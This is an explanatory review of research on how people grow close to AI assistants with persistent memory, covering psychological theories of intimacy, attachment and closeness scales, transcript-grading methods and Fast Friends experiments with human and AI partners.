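# Measuring how intimacy grows between people and AI assistants that remember them

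## What does it mean for a relationship with an AI to grow more intimate?

A chatbot with persistent memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. People who talk to such a system for weeks or months often tell it more about themselves over time, including more private things, and some come to call it a friend. Psychologists have studied how intimacy grows between people in this way since the 1970s, and research on chatbots takes most of its theory and much of its vocabulary from their work.

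In an invented example, a user asks an assistant in their first session how to dry jasmine flowers for tea and gets the answer anyone would get. The assistant opens their fortieth session by asking, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" She replies that it has, that the tea is for her sister, and that the two of them have hardly spoken since their father's funeral. The assistant's question comes from a real interview with a user of AI companions, reported in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026). The interviewee liked that the AI resumed a shared activity without announcing that it remembered.

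Between the two sessions, this user has started talking about a wider range of topics and taking emotional risks. She may also feel close to the assistant, miss it on days she doesn't use it, or find decisions harder without its advice. One of these changes can happen without the others, so a study that measures one has not measured the rest.

### How disclosure deepens

The standard account of how relationships widen and deepen is social penetration theory, which the American social psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973. They held that people grow close in a "gradual and orderly fashion from superficial to intimate levels of exchange", mainly through self-disclosure, or telling each other about themselves. The textbook chapter *Social Penetration Theory* describes their model of personality as an onion. The outer layer holds facts that anyone can see or ask about,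 such as age or home town. The layers beneath hold attitudes that a person shows to some people and hides from others. The core holds self-concept, unresolved conflicts and deeply felt emotions, which people guard most closely.

Disclosure varies in breadth and depth. Breadth is the range of topics, though *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of personalised chatbots, also includes the detail within each topic and the time people spend on it. Depth is how personal the information feels. Nodding acquaintances typically discuss a range of topics without revealing anything that feels personal. A summer romance typically has depth without breadth, as does a user's relationship with an assistant when she discusses only her divorce, in painful detail.

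EBSCO's reference entry *Social penetration theory* divides the growth of intimacy into four stages. In orientation, people make small talk and are polite. In the exploratory affective stage, they begin to share feelings and opinions on moderately personal matters, and many friendships go no further. In the affective stage, they discuss private matters, but also criticise each other and argue. In stable exchange, they freely share their innermost thoughts and feelings, and each can predict how the other will react. The stages have no fixed thresholds, so researchers who analyse transcripts tend to sort disclosures into a few ordered levels of depth, a practice *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes in its review of the field.

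People keep estimating a relationship's rewards and costs, and this estimate leads them to become more intimate, an idea that Altman and Taylor took from the social exchange theory of John Thibaut and Harold Kelley. The outcome of a relationship is its expected rewards minus its expected costs. A new roommate may offer company and laughter, but he may also mock whatever one confides in him. People compare the outcome with two standards. The comparison level is what they have come to expect from relationships of that type, and it determines whether they feel satisfied. The comparison level of alternatives is the best they think they could get elsewhere, and it determines whether they stay. Someone whose outcome is below the first standard but above the second will stay in a relationship that makes them unhappy.

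Several predictions follow that researchers can test against transcripts and questionnaires. Peripheral topics should come up earlier and more often than private ones. Arthur VanLear, a communication scholar at the University of Connecticut, analysed conversations in developing relationships and found that 65 percent of the talk was about public matters, 19 percent was about semiprivate ones and 2 percent was intimate, while the other 14 percent revealed nothing about the speaker. If 2 percent of turns were intimate, a 25-turn chat would contain an average of half an intimate turn, so researchers could learn very little about depth from a single session. Depth should also increase quickly at first, then more slowly as talk nears guarded matters. Disclosure should be reciprocal, with partners sharing at roughly equal depth, especially early on. In a failing relationship, the process should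 reverse, with people closing off private subjects but continuing surface talk for a long time afterwards.

Altman later gave up the idea that relationships move only toward greater openness. He came to think that people also want privacy, and that the tension between the two produces cycles of disclosure and withdrawal. If a user tracked over forty sessions goes quiet for two weeks, the relationship may be fading or may only be in the withdrawn part of a cycle. Sandra Petronio, a communication theorist, raised the more basic objection that people reveal private things to release tension, express themselves or gain control, without wanting a bond. Passengers sometimes confide in strangers on trains because they expect never to see them again, and a first session with a chatbot may work the same way. Deep disclosure on the first day is therefore weak evidence of a relationship, and a change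 from that user's own starting point is better evidence.

### Feeling understood

In 1988, Harry Reis and Phil Shaver proposed a different account of how intimacy grows. Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, describes their model as in part "an antidote to models that equated intimacy with self-disclosure". In the model, one person says something revealing, the other responds, and the first person interprets the response. Intimacy grows if the speaker feels understood (the listener has grasped the facts and the feelings), validated (the listener accepts and values the speaker) and cared for. Reis calls this combination perceived partner responsiveness. It concerns what matters most to a person. In his example, a partner who admires someone's taste for sushi counts for less than one who values their commitment to raising children with a social conscience.

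Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, tested the model with diaries. After every social encounter of ten minutes or more, students rated how much they had disclosed, how much the partner had disclosed, how responsive the partner seemed and how intimate the encounter felt. The first study covered 69 students and 1,494 one-to-one encounters over a week. Responsiveness explained almost none of the link between self-disclosure and intimacy, since controlling for it lowered the standardised path only from .49 to .47. But the researchers had measured responsiveness with a single item, about feeling accepted. In the second study, with 89 students and 3,955 encounters over two weeks, they asked about feeling understood, accepted and cared for. Controlling for responsiveness then lowered the path from self-disclosure to intimacy from .31 to .22, and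 the path from the partner's disclosure from .40 to .32.

The two mechanisms look complementary in these results. Responsiveness accounts for part of the effect of disclosure, but disclosure by either side still predicts intimacy once responsiveness is taken into account. A weakness of the diaries is that one person supplied every rating at one sitting, so a good mood could have raised them all.

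In the second study, disclosing emotions predicted intimacy (.37), but disclosing facts did not (−.01). The number of personal facts a user has given a chatbot, such as her name, employer and town, is therefore a poor proxy for intimacy. It does measure how exposed her data are, which may matter a good deal.

The chain from disclosure through responsiveness to closeness also appears with chatbots, at least within one conversation. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, had 158 people talk to a chatbot that asked either shallow or deep questions and replied in either a warm or a factual style. Deeper questions led people to disclose more about themselves. People who disclosed more tended to see the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive tended to feel closer to it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms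 that help humans bond with AI*, reports that depth increased closeness only by this indirect route, and that most participants were young Italian adults. The experimenters controlled the questions and the reply style but not how responsive the chatbot seemed, so the later links in the chain are correlational.

### Intimacy, closeness, attachment and dependence

Writers on AI companions often use these four words interchangeably. Intimacy is best used for the process just described, in which people disclose, respond and feel the effect. Closeness is the felt connection, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. The two overlap heavily in practice. Laurenceau and colleagues asked about "closeness" rather than "intimacy" in their second study mainly so that participants wouldn't think they meant sex.

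Relationship scientists also define closeness more strictly. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, use an older definition in which a relationship is close when the partners influence each other strongly, often, over a long time and across many kinds of activity. Chatbots do fairly well on frequency and duration but badly on mutual influence, since a user can change little about a chatbot except its outputs. A person can therefore report feeling very close to a chatbot without having a close relationship with it by this definition.

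Attachment is a lasting bond marked by distress at separation and a wish to return. Whether bonds with AI ever meet the clinical definition is disputed, and separations are hard to observe. One occurred in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) recounts that widespread complaints led the company to restore it for a time. Some of the users who complained may have been grieving and others had presumably lost a tool that suited them, but the complaints alone are not enough to tell the two groups apart.

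A person depends on the system when she can no longer easily do without it, whatever she feels about it. Under Thibaut and Kelley's second standard, a user who gets little from the assistant may still keep returning because nothing else is available at two in the morning. Habit can also keep her returning. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which users' bonds rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguished closeness from overreliance, which they tested by checking whether people would accept the AI's impossible suggestions for new uses of a household object.

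### How persistent memory works

A language model produces each reply from the text in its context window, which is limited to what it can process at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest message. Talking to the model does not change it, and a new session starts with a fresh window. Persistent memory means that software saves information from one session and places it in the window during a later one.

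A summary is the simplest thing to save. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, software rewrote a running summary of all earlier sessions at the end of each day and inserted it into the instructions for the next day. Summaries are compact, but the model cannot use what they leave out. A summary may record that a user is estranged from her sister but omit the joke she made about it.

Retrieval preserves more of the original wording. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) studied 24 students who talked to a voice agent called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. At every turn, InteLLA searches earlier conversations for relevant fragments and adds them to the context window. It also stores a summary after each session and uses that session's history to generate an opening for the next one that refers to earlier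 talk. Other designs add forgetting. MemoryBank, described in Guo and colleagues' survey of memory systems, adjusts what it retains according to age and importance.

Generated openings make a disclosure trajectory, the sequence of depths over turns or sessions, harder to interpret. Altman and Taylor thought that once someone had confided something intimate, later talk could return to that subject at the same depth with little resistance. A generated opening can return to it before the user has typed a word. If the stored history contains the quarrel with the sister, session forty-one may start at the depth where session forty ended. A chart of rising depth would not show whether the increase came from the user or the software.

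Perceived memory, or how far a user feels remembered, is a separate concept. One person interviewed by Guo and colleagues was happily singing karaoke when their AI companion asked "are you okay?" The companion had accurately recalled a low mood from two days earlier, but the question was out of place. Sumida and colleagues measured perceived memory with two items, one on whether the agent remembers past conversations and one on whether it "understands me". The second item is very close to Reis's concept of felt understanding. Memory may thus increase closeness by making people feel understood, but people who already feel close may also give the system more credit for remembering.

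### A partner with nothing to disclose

All of this theory describes two people who each have private things to reveal and something to lose by revealing them. Smith and colleagues point out that chatbots have no memories, fears or experiences to reveal. A reply that includes "I get lonely too" is text that suits the conversation, and it tells the user no private fact about anyone. The chatbot risks no ridicule or betrayal by producing it. It has no competing obligations, does not tire and cannot be bored. Keeler and Murphy (2026), in *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, worry that users get the benefits of a relationship without the reciprocal effort that keeps one going between people.

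The mismatch affects the theory's predictions as well as its definitions. In a human pair, the more cautious person sets the pace. With a chatbot, only the user has any caution, and the rest depends on how the developer trained and instructed the system, which can match a disclosure of any depth at any hour. Disclosure is also easier for the user because she has less judgment to fear and no need to return the attention. Altman and Taylor's theory therefore implies faster and deeper disclosure than between two human strangers. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users tend to tell agents highly sensitive things that they would not tell other people. Memory gives users one reason for caution, since a stored confession can resurface at the wrong moment, though it is unclear how many consider that when they type. The user can also withdraw from the chatbot, but the chatbot will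 not become more distant unless its provider changes it.

Sumida and colleagues reasonably use theories of human relationships as "a testable scaffold" and leave open whether people relate to agents as they do to each other. The user still has layers of personality to reveal and weighs rewards against drawbacks, so researchers can test predictions about the user's side of the relationship.

A University of Oslo doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), drew on interviews with 18 established users of the companion app Replika and on repeated interviews and questionnaires with two overlapping groups of new users, of 25 and 28 people. It found that relationships developed mostly as social penetration theory predicts, if the theory's requirement of mutual disclosure is dropped. New users' disclosure followed four patterns, which the thesis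 links to perceived rewards and costs. Some users regarded talk about their daily activities as intimate, though an outside coder would probably have scored it as shallow. The samples are small and come from a single product, so they show that the theory can describe such users but not how common those users are.

Reis's model requires even less of the partner. He concluded from research on human couples and friends that feeling supported matters more than being supported, and in his data on married couples, one spouse's regard improved the other's well-being only to the extent that the other perceived it. If intimacy depends on perception, a chatbot's lack of an inner life doesn't prevent the user from feeling it. Smith and colleagues describe a "dual consciousness" in which people feel connected to a chatbot even though they know it cannot care about them. Even an invented biography seems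 to foster closeness. In the experiment reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, when AI-generated fictional characters disclosed more about themselves, people disclosed more in return and felt closer to them.

Theories of human relationships are harder to apply when one partner is a chatbot. "Reciprocity" now means a match between what a user reveals and what a model generates, and the existing explanations for it no longer lead to the same prediction. If people reciprocate because a confidence makes the other person seem trustworthy, the effect could well carry over to a chatbot, but if they do it to settle an emotional debt, it is odd that anyone should feel indebted to software. When a prediction fails and there is no human comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or the chatbot is too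 unlike a person.

### Companions and general-purpose assistants

Replika's maker markets it as a companion. Users choose its name and appearance, and can specify whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as a tool for tasks and cautions against relying on it emotionally. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, who all spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Use mostly followed the branding but overlapped considerably. Some people used Replika as a writing assistant, and others used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

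Because of that crossover, the product's name is a poor guide to the relationship, though it still affects how one should read a change. Someone who sets Replika to "romantic partner" has asked for affection, so escalation, meaning a rise across sessions in depth, affection or declared status, is roughly what she signed up for. The user with the jasmine asked for drying instructions, so the same forty transcripts would need more explaining in her case, beginning with who first brought up the sister. This is true under any of the definitions of a companion that providers and lawmakers use.

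## How is intimacy with an AI measured?

Researchers can measure whether a user has grown closer to her AI assistant by asking her, analysing what she types or tracking what she does. Most studies rely mainly on asking, because it costs little money and she may feel close to the assistant without ever typing anything about it.

### Asking people how close they feel

The best-known tool is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale (IOS), a single question that the psychologists Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan published in 1992. Respondents look at seven pairs of circles, in which one circle stands for them and the other for their partner. The circles are separate in the first pair and overlap almost completely in the last. Respondents pick the pair that best describes the relationship, which takes less than a minute. The scale's creators wanted it to replace the Relationship Closeness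 Inventory, a questionnaire with 69 items about how often two people meet, how many things they do together and how much one influences the other.

Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, gave the IOS to 772 American adults, who answered about partners, friends or acquaintances. IOS scores correlated at .85 with an index combining six other closeness measures. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 492 students rated an unfamiliar partner after a 15-minute written exchange, and the IOS correlated less strongly, at .72, with a longer closeness questionnaire. Each measure therefore accounted for only about half of the variation in the other.

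The same experimenters cite a two-week retest correlation of .86, meaning that people who choose more overlap than others mostly still do so two weeks later. According to *The effectiveness of group interpersonal synchrony in young autistic adults’ work environment*, a trial protocol that uses the scale, this figure comes from 31 people. With so few people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .73 to .93.

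Even if the reliability of .86 is right, the IOS can detect growth across a group but can hardly confirm it for a single user. The students used a version with nine pictures, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. At that spread, one person's answer would have to move by almost two pictures before random variation became an unlikely explanation, and the average rise during the exchange was only a little over one. Baader, Starmer and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version*, tested an 11-point version on 751 people. Finer steps help when people feel stuck between two pictures, but they don't reduce fluctuations in how close people feel.

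Other questions are about disclosure. Sumida and colleagues had students rate ten statements after every session, including one about feeling comfortable with a wide range of topics and one about feeling comfortable with personal matters. These two correspond roughly to breadth and depth. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports weekly ratings from 0 to 100 in a month-long trial. Comfort in sharing personal information averaged 68, while the other signs of attachment, such as sadness when conversations ended, averaged between 42 and 50.

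Feeling comfortable disclosing something is different from disclosing it. A user may feel free to tell the assistant anything but have nothing to tell. Another user may feel very uneasy describing her father's debts but do so because she needs help with a letter to his bank.

Researchers can measure intimacy with questions based on Reis and Shaver's model, which cover whether the partner understands, accepts and cares. In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an eight-item scale from this tradition to survey 50 people who had an intimate relationship with a chatbot and 100 who had one with a human partner. The surveys differed only in whether they used the word "chatbot" or "partner". Some items cover the partner's empathic responses and others cover how much each side discloses, so a high total could come from a user who confides a great deal or from one who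 feels well understood.

### Scales made for relationships with AI

The first such scales adapted questionnaires about human attachment. Yang and Oshio's Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, for example, measures anxiety ("I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me") and avoidance ("I prefer to keep distance from the AI"). More recent scales start from what AI users say about their own experience.

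Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with AI systems. They turned the interviews into 51 statements, tested most of them on 673 users with an average age of 23, and kept 20. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory has four parts of five items each:

- **Emotional realism** is the belief that the AI's care and the relationship are genuine.
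- **Separation anxiety** is distress at losing the AI or being cut off from it.
- **Emotional investment** covers confiding in the AI, telling it about daily life and comforting it.
- **Romantic intimacy** covers feeling sweetness at the thought of the AI, milestones such as a proposal, and starting sexual conversations.

The items have high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was .91), and total scores correlated at .54 with the anxiety part of Yang and Oshio's scale. Average scores were 2.23 out of 5 for people who saw the AI as a tool or assistant, 3.59 for those who saw it as a confidant, and 4.17 for those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. Comparing these groups is a fairly easy test of the scale, since anyone who calls an AI a romantic partner ought to agree with statements about romance.

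In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) developed a 12-item scale with 467 English-speaking users and checked it on another 249. Every item completes a sentence that begins "My connection with [companion's name]". Seven items form a factor called eudaimonic exchange. They describe the connection as fulfilling, inspiring, satisfying, meaningful, collaborative, a purposeful exchange, and something that makes the user better. The other five form a factor called connective coordination, which covers being in each other's presence, focusing on each other, experiencing things together, caring mutually, and having a strong bond.

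Banks expected companionship to go with less interest in the AI's practical usefulness. Connective coordination was slightly associated with less interest, but eudaimonic exchange was strongly associated with more, with a standardised coefficient of .78. That is understandable, because "collaborative" and "makes me better" could describe a good statistics tutor. If the jasmine user's total rose over forty sessions, the assistant might only have become more useful to her, so a researcher interested in intimacy should report the two factors separately and pay more attention to connective coordination. The factors are not entirely distinct, though. They correlated at .70 in the first sample and .77 in the second, and one common index of the two-factor model's fit was poorer than researchers usually want.

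*Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) offers a five-item scale designed to separate emotional dependence from task use and time spent. The scale was tested on 5,855 participants.

It is not yet clear how well these scales detect change. Both Chen and colleagues and Banks surveyed each person only once. In Banks's first sample, scores had no detectable link to how many months ago users had created their companions. Bonds may form early and then level off, or people whose bonds faded may have left before the survey.

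### Analysing what people type

Intimacy can also be measured from transcripts, which don't depend on people's memory or their willingness to admit to a feeling. The simplest analysis counts words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that calculates what share of the words in a text appear on each of its word lists. Its self-disclosure score combines three lists: self-related pronouns ("I", "my"), emotion words ("happy", "cry") and words about social life ("friend", "family").

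LIWC always gives the same text the same score and can process a million messages overnight, but it doesn't take account of what a sentence means. It counts five of the six words in "My friends love my happy dog" towards disclosure, and none of the words in "The biopsy came back and there is nothing left to try". LIWC measures how densely someone uses personal vocabulary. Over many messages, this is probably somewhat related to depth of disclosure, but it would be rash to infer depth from a single message's score.

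Software that looks for identifying details can miss intimate messages that contain none, such as one about feeling lonely during one's parents' divorce. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. A commercial detector found names, organisations or other identifiers in over 70 percent of queries, though many of the names could belong to characters in stories. To catch such messages, the researchers also had GPT-4 label sensitive topics, which it found in almost 15 percent of queries. They read 20 flagged conversations per topic and, after dropping one unreliable topic, found that the labels were right 87 percent of the time on average. They did not check unflagged conversations in the same way, so the 87 percent figure doesn't measure how many disclosures GPT-4 missed.

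Human coders can follow allusions and irony, but they are slow and need permission to read the conversations. They also disagree with each other. When two of Chen and colleagues' coders independently recoded six interviews, they agreed on 72 to 83 percent of the coding.

*Beyond Small Talk* provides a scale of disclosure depth that a language model can apply to one message at a time. The examples below are invented.

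| Level | Content | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | No disclosure | "Thanks, that works." | Set apart as filler and not graded |
| D1 | Public facts | "I'm off to the garden centre this afternoon." | No type of disclosure present |
| D2 | Preferences and habits | "I like having the kitchen to myself in the morning." | At least one type present, all at low depth |
| D3 | Personal meaning | "Drying the flowers keeps my father's routine going." | Exactly one type at high depth |
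| D4 | Emotional vulnerability | "I shouted at her at the funeral, and I'm too ashamed to ring." | Two or three types at high depth |

The three types of disclosure are informational, cognitive and emotional, or roughly facts, thoughts and feelings. The model first rates each type as absent, low depth or high depth. A fixed rule then converts the three ratings into a level.

The rule does not always match the descriptions. "I'm frightened all the time" is emotionally vulnerable, but it gets D3 if only its emotional content counts as deep. The model also found no disclosure of any type in 99.7 percent of the messages written to be D1, so its results could not have distinguished them from D0. Anyone grading real chats has to separate small talk from public facts some other way or merge the two levels.

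It is also hard to write a message that a model grader will rate as D3. The researchers had one model write messages at a set depth and another, Phi-4, grade them, with up to twelve attempts per message. In a comparison of graders, Phi-4 eventually accepted every message at the other three graded levels but only 76 percent at D3. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the figure for D3 was 71 percent. Most of the failures were one level too high or too low. These percentages do not measure how often either grader would agree with a person.

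Sumida and colleagues did make that comparison for their own labels. They had GPT-4.1 annotate every turn for features such as emotion, vulnerability and disclosure, and its agreement with two human raters averaged a Cohen's kappa of .62. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that a person and a model each label 20 turns out of 100 as deep. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68 turns on average. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (.88 − .68) / (1 − .68), or about .62. That is respectable, but the model missed 6 of the 20 turns that the person labelled deep, and labelled 6 others deep that the person did not.

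For a study of growth, it matters most whether the rate of such errors stays constant. If the model misses three deep turns in ten throughout, the trend will look flatter than it is. If it misses more of them once messages become short and allusive, measured intimacy can fall when actual intimacy has not. A single kappa for the whole study cannot rule this out, and an average kappa across many labels can hide poor agreement on some of them. Agreement between outside raters also does not show that the user found the message intimate.

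### Tracking what people do

With access to a provider's logs, researchers can count how often users return, how long they stay and how often they make contact without a notification or scheduled check-in. These counts don't require users to reflect on their feelings or report them accurately. But each count can be high for reasons other than intimacy. A user may return daily to work on a thesis, or have a long session because the assistant keeps getting a recipe wrong.

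Counts of return visits can indicate attachment only when people are free to stay away. In many experiments, participants return because the experimenters asked them to. Sumida and colleagues had students talk to the agent once a day, and Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to theirs every weekday for five to ten minutes.

Time with an AI is a weak indicator of intimacy, even in ordinary use. In Chen and colleagues' survey, bonding scores correlated at .27 with daily time spent with the AI and at .44 with the share of interaction that was emotional. Participants estimated both the time and the share themselves, so usage logs might give different correlations.

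Actions that require people to give something up are more convincing than ticking a box to say they would miss the AI. The students who rated an unfamiliar partner also played a trust game, in which they could gain or lose real money by transferring it to that partner. About 47 percent transferred the maximum, which left so little variation that the experimenters dropped the measure. Kirk and colleagues looked at whether people would give something up to say goodbye to the AI. Some people may do so out of politeness or curiosity, but that should be about equally common in every group of a randomised trial. The larger limitation is that a farewell happens only once, so it can show that one group ended up more attached than another, but not how anyone's attachment grew.

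### When the measures disagree

Imagine the following readings for the jasmine user:

| Measure | Session 5 | Session 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with personal matters (1 to 7) | 3 | 6 |
| IOS (1 to 7) | 2 | 4 |
| Average words per message | 45 | 9 |
| Deepest message | D4 | D1 |
| Sessions that week | 2 | 6 |

The questionnaires and the visits suggest that she has grown closer to the assistant, but the transcript suggests that she has withdrawn. In session 5 she explained the quarrel at the funeral at length. In session 40 she typed only "It happened again", which was enough because the assistant had the quarrel in its persistent memory. A grader that sees only those three words has no reason to rate them above D1, while a coder who could also see the stored history might well choose D4.

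Her numbers would be the same if she had stopped confiding in the assistant, now chatted briefly about tea, and felt comfortable because nothing was at stake. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to read her messages alongside what the system had retrieved, or ask her about particular messages soon after she sent them.

Real studies produce similar conflicts between measures. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, students who believed their partner was an AI wrote about 8 percent less and felt less close than those who believed it was human, but the two groups' LIWC disclosure scores were practically identical. Among students who discussed deep topics with a supposedly human partner, LIWC disclosure scores did not correlate significantly with how close they felt (.12).

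Two questionnaire items can also change in opposite directions. Across all the versions of the AI that Kirk and colleagues tested, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, while the feeling of being understood and connected fell by about 1.7. If they had averaged the two into one attachment score, it would have barely changed.

### Does a score mean the same thing about an AI?

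A questionnaire is invariant across two groups if people with the same underlying closeness give the same answers in both. Without invariance, a difference in scores may reflect how people read the questions rather than how close they feel. In Masterson and colleagues' study, chatbot users averaged 5.70 out of 7 for intimacy, while the two groups with human partners averaged 6.16 and 6.18. The items were internally consistent, but that doesn't establish invariance. A woman rating how much her husband discloses is judging how much of his private life he lets her see, whereas a woman rating a chatbot can only be judging its text. Wei and colleagues found their dependence scale invariant across sex and stage of schooling, but that doesn't justify comparing scores for chatbots with scores for friends.

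The IOS has a similar problem. Gächter and colleagues validated it on relationships between people. Someone whose assistant drafts her emails and echoes her opinions might choose heavily overlapping circles because it feels like an extension of herself, even if she has no sense of being close to somebody. Banks's results are mildly reassuring, since the IOS was more strongly related to connective coordination (.51) than to eudaimonic exchange (.21). It would be more reassuring if researchers also asked people why they chose their circles.

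What one person means by "close" can also change over time. A user may compare the assistant with a search engine in her first week and with her friends by her tenth. If so, she is now judging closeness by a higher standard, and her score could stay flat even as the bond grew.

Ceiling effects can hide growth in intimacy. Every group in Masterson and colleagues' study scored near the top, probably because the study recruited only people who already described their relationship as intimate. In Chen and colleagues' survey, people who saw the AI as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only .39. A scale like this could record these users becoming less close to the AI, but it has little room to record them becoming closer. Chen and colleagues also warn that people who use AI purely as a tool may cluster at the bottom, which would make it harder to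 detect when they begin to see it as a friend.

Social desirability bias is a particular worry for items about romance and sex, which some users will be embarrassed to answer honestly. Constant embarrassment would mostly lower the scores. But the embarrassment may well fade over a long study, as users get used to the survey or as relationships with AI become more ordinary, and the resulting rise in scores would look exactly like growing intimacy.

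Another problem is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Researchers usually guard against this by wording some items in reverse, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. Chen and colleagues removed all their reversed items because these formed a separate factor, and Banks cut them before the first survey because they were not true opposites of the other items. Both decisions are defensible, but as a result, someone who agrees with everything scores as deeply bonded to an AI on either scale.

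## Can one conversation make people feel close to an AI?

Most experiments on closeness to AI use the Fast Friends procedure, a method psychologists have used since the 1990s to make two strangers feel close in under an hour. A comparison group makes small talk instead, so researchers can check whether people grew closer because of what they talked about or merely because they spent time talking.

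### The Fast Friends procedure

*The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (Aron, Melinat and colleagues, 1997) describes a task that students could do in pairs during a class. Each pair gets three sets of twelve slips of paper and spends 15 minutes on each set. The students take turns reading a slip aloud, and both respond to it. The first set includes a question about whom they would most like as a dinner guest. In the second, they share their most terrible memory. In the third, they tell each other when they last cried in front of someone and ask for advice on a personal problem. Pairs in the control group also get 36 slips and 45 minutes, but their slips cover topics like haircuts and the advantages of artificial Christmas trees.

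In the first experiment, students who answered the personal questions averaged 4.06 on a seven-point closeness scale, while those who made small talk averaged 3.25. The scale combined the IOS, the measure with overlapping circles, with two questions about how close the relationship felt compared with others. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large, but the experiment had only 50 pairs, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.5 standard deviations.

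The original procedure had other elements, which the researchers varied in two more experiments. With 71 pairs, neither disagreeing about issues that mattered to them nor being led to expect to like each other made a detectable difference to how close partners felt. With 69 pairs, mentioning getting close in the instructions made no overall difference. These experiments could have missed small effects but probably not large ones. When the researchers later paired 222 students on the spot, without matching them, average closeness was 4.02, almost the same as in the first experiment.

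The result about instructions suggests that students did not report closeness simply to please the experimenters. However, introverted pairs ended up much less close than extraverted pairs when nobody had mentioned closeness, but nearly as close when it was the stated goal.

As well as disclosing things about themselves, students following the slips have to praise each other, list what they seem to have in common and make statements that begin with "we". The experiment therefore shows that the full set of tasks creates more closeness than small talk, but not how much of the effect comes from disclosure alone.

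The students' average IOS score across the three experiments was 3.82. A separate group of 296 students at the same university gave the closest relationship in their lives an average of 4.65. About 30 percent of that group rated their closest relationship lower than the average score for a partner after 45 minutes. Aron and colleagues acknowledged that people may use the scale differently for a stranger. They had set out to produce only a temporary feeling of closeness, and thought it unlikely that the procedure creates loyalty, dependence or commitment. Follow-up answers about 58 pairs, collected seven weeks after one experiment, showed that 57 percent had talked again and 35 percent had done something together. But the partners were in the same class, and some of them would have got to know each other anyway.

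### The same questions over text

People mostly type to AI systems, so it matters whether the procedure works without faces and voices. In *Not such fast friends?*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) had 286 pairs of students who didn't know each other spend 36 minutes on either the personal or the small-talk questions. Some pairs talked across a table, and others sent messages on iPhones from separate cubicles.

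Face to face, average closeness was 3.25 after personal questions and 2.74 after small talk. Over text, the averages were 2.89 and 2.48. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two settings in how much personal questions helped, though they had predicted a weaker effect over text. The advantage of personal questions was about half as large as in 1997, measured on nearly the same scale.

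Pairs who texted felt less close overall and reported disclosing less. Typing a message on a phone can take up to three times as long as speaking it, and the researchers deliberately gave everyone the same amount of time. In their exploratory analysis, less disclosure went with feeling less understood and cared for, which in turn went with less closeness. A chatbot replies almost instantly, so a person chatting with one could get through more questions in 36 minutes than two people texting. Comparisons between human and AI partners need to account for this difference in speed.

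### When a language model writes the answers

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports experiments in which 492 students at German universities each spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with what they took to be a live partner. Researchers at the University of Freiburg had collected all the partners' answers in advance to control for the difference in speed between human and AI replies. Half the sets of answers came from students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, in February 2024. The researchers told it in one sentence to invent six typical 25-year-old students and answer as each of them.

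Each participant read a short introduction to the partner and rated how close they felt. They then answered eight small-talk questions or eight deep ones. After each answer, they read the partner's answer to the same question, sometimes after a random delay of 3 to 10 seconds that made the exchange seem live. The partner never responded to anything the participant had written, so a cheerful answer could follow a sad one.

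These results are for the 322 students who believed their partner was human. Scores are on a nine-picture version of the IOS. Each starting score is the final score minus the reported rise.

| Topic | Who wrote the answers | Start | End | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Students | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
| Small talk | PaLM 2 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| Deep talk | Students | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
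| Deep talk | PaLM 2 | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |

After deep talk, people felt closer to PaLM 2's invented students (4.48) than to the real ones (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the real students, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, closeness was about the same after deep talk (4.17) as after small talk (4.06), although the researchers had expected deep talk to produce more, as it did in 1997.

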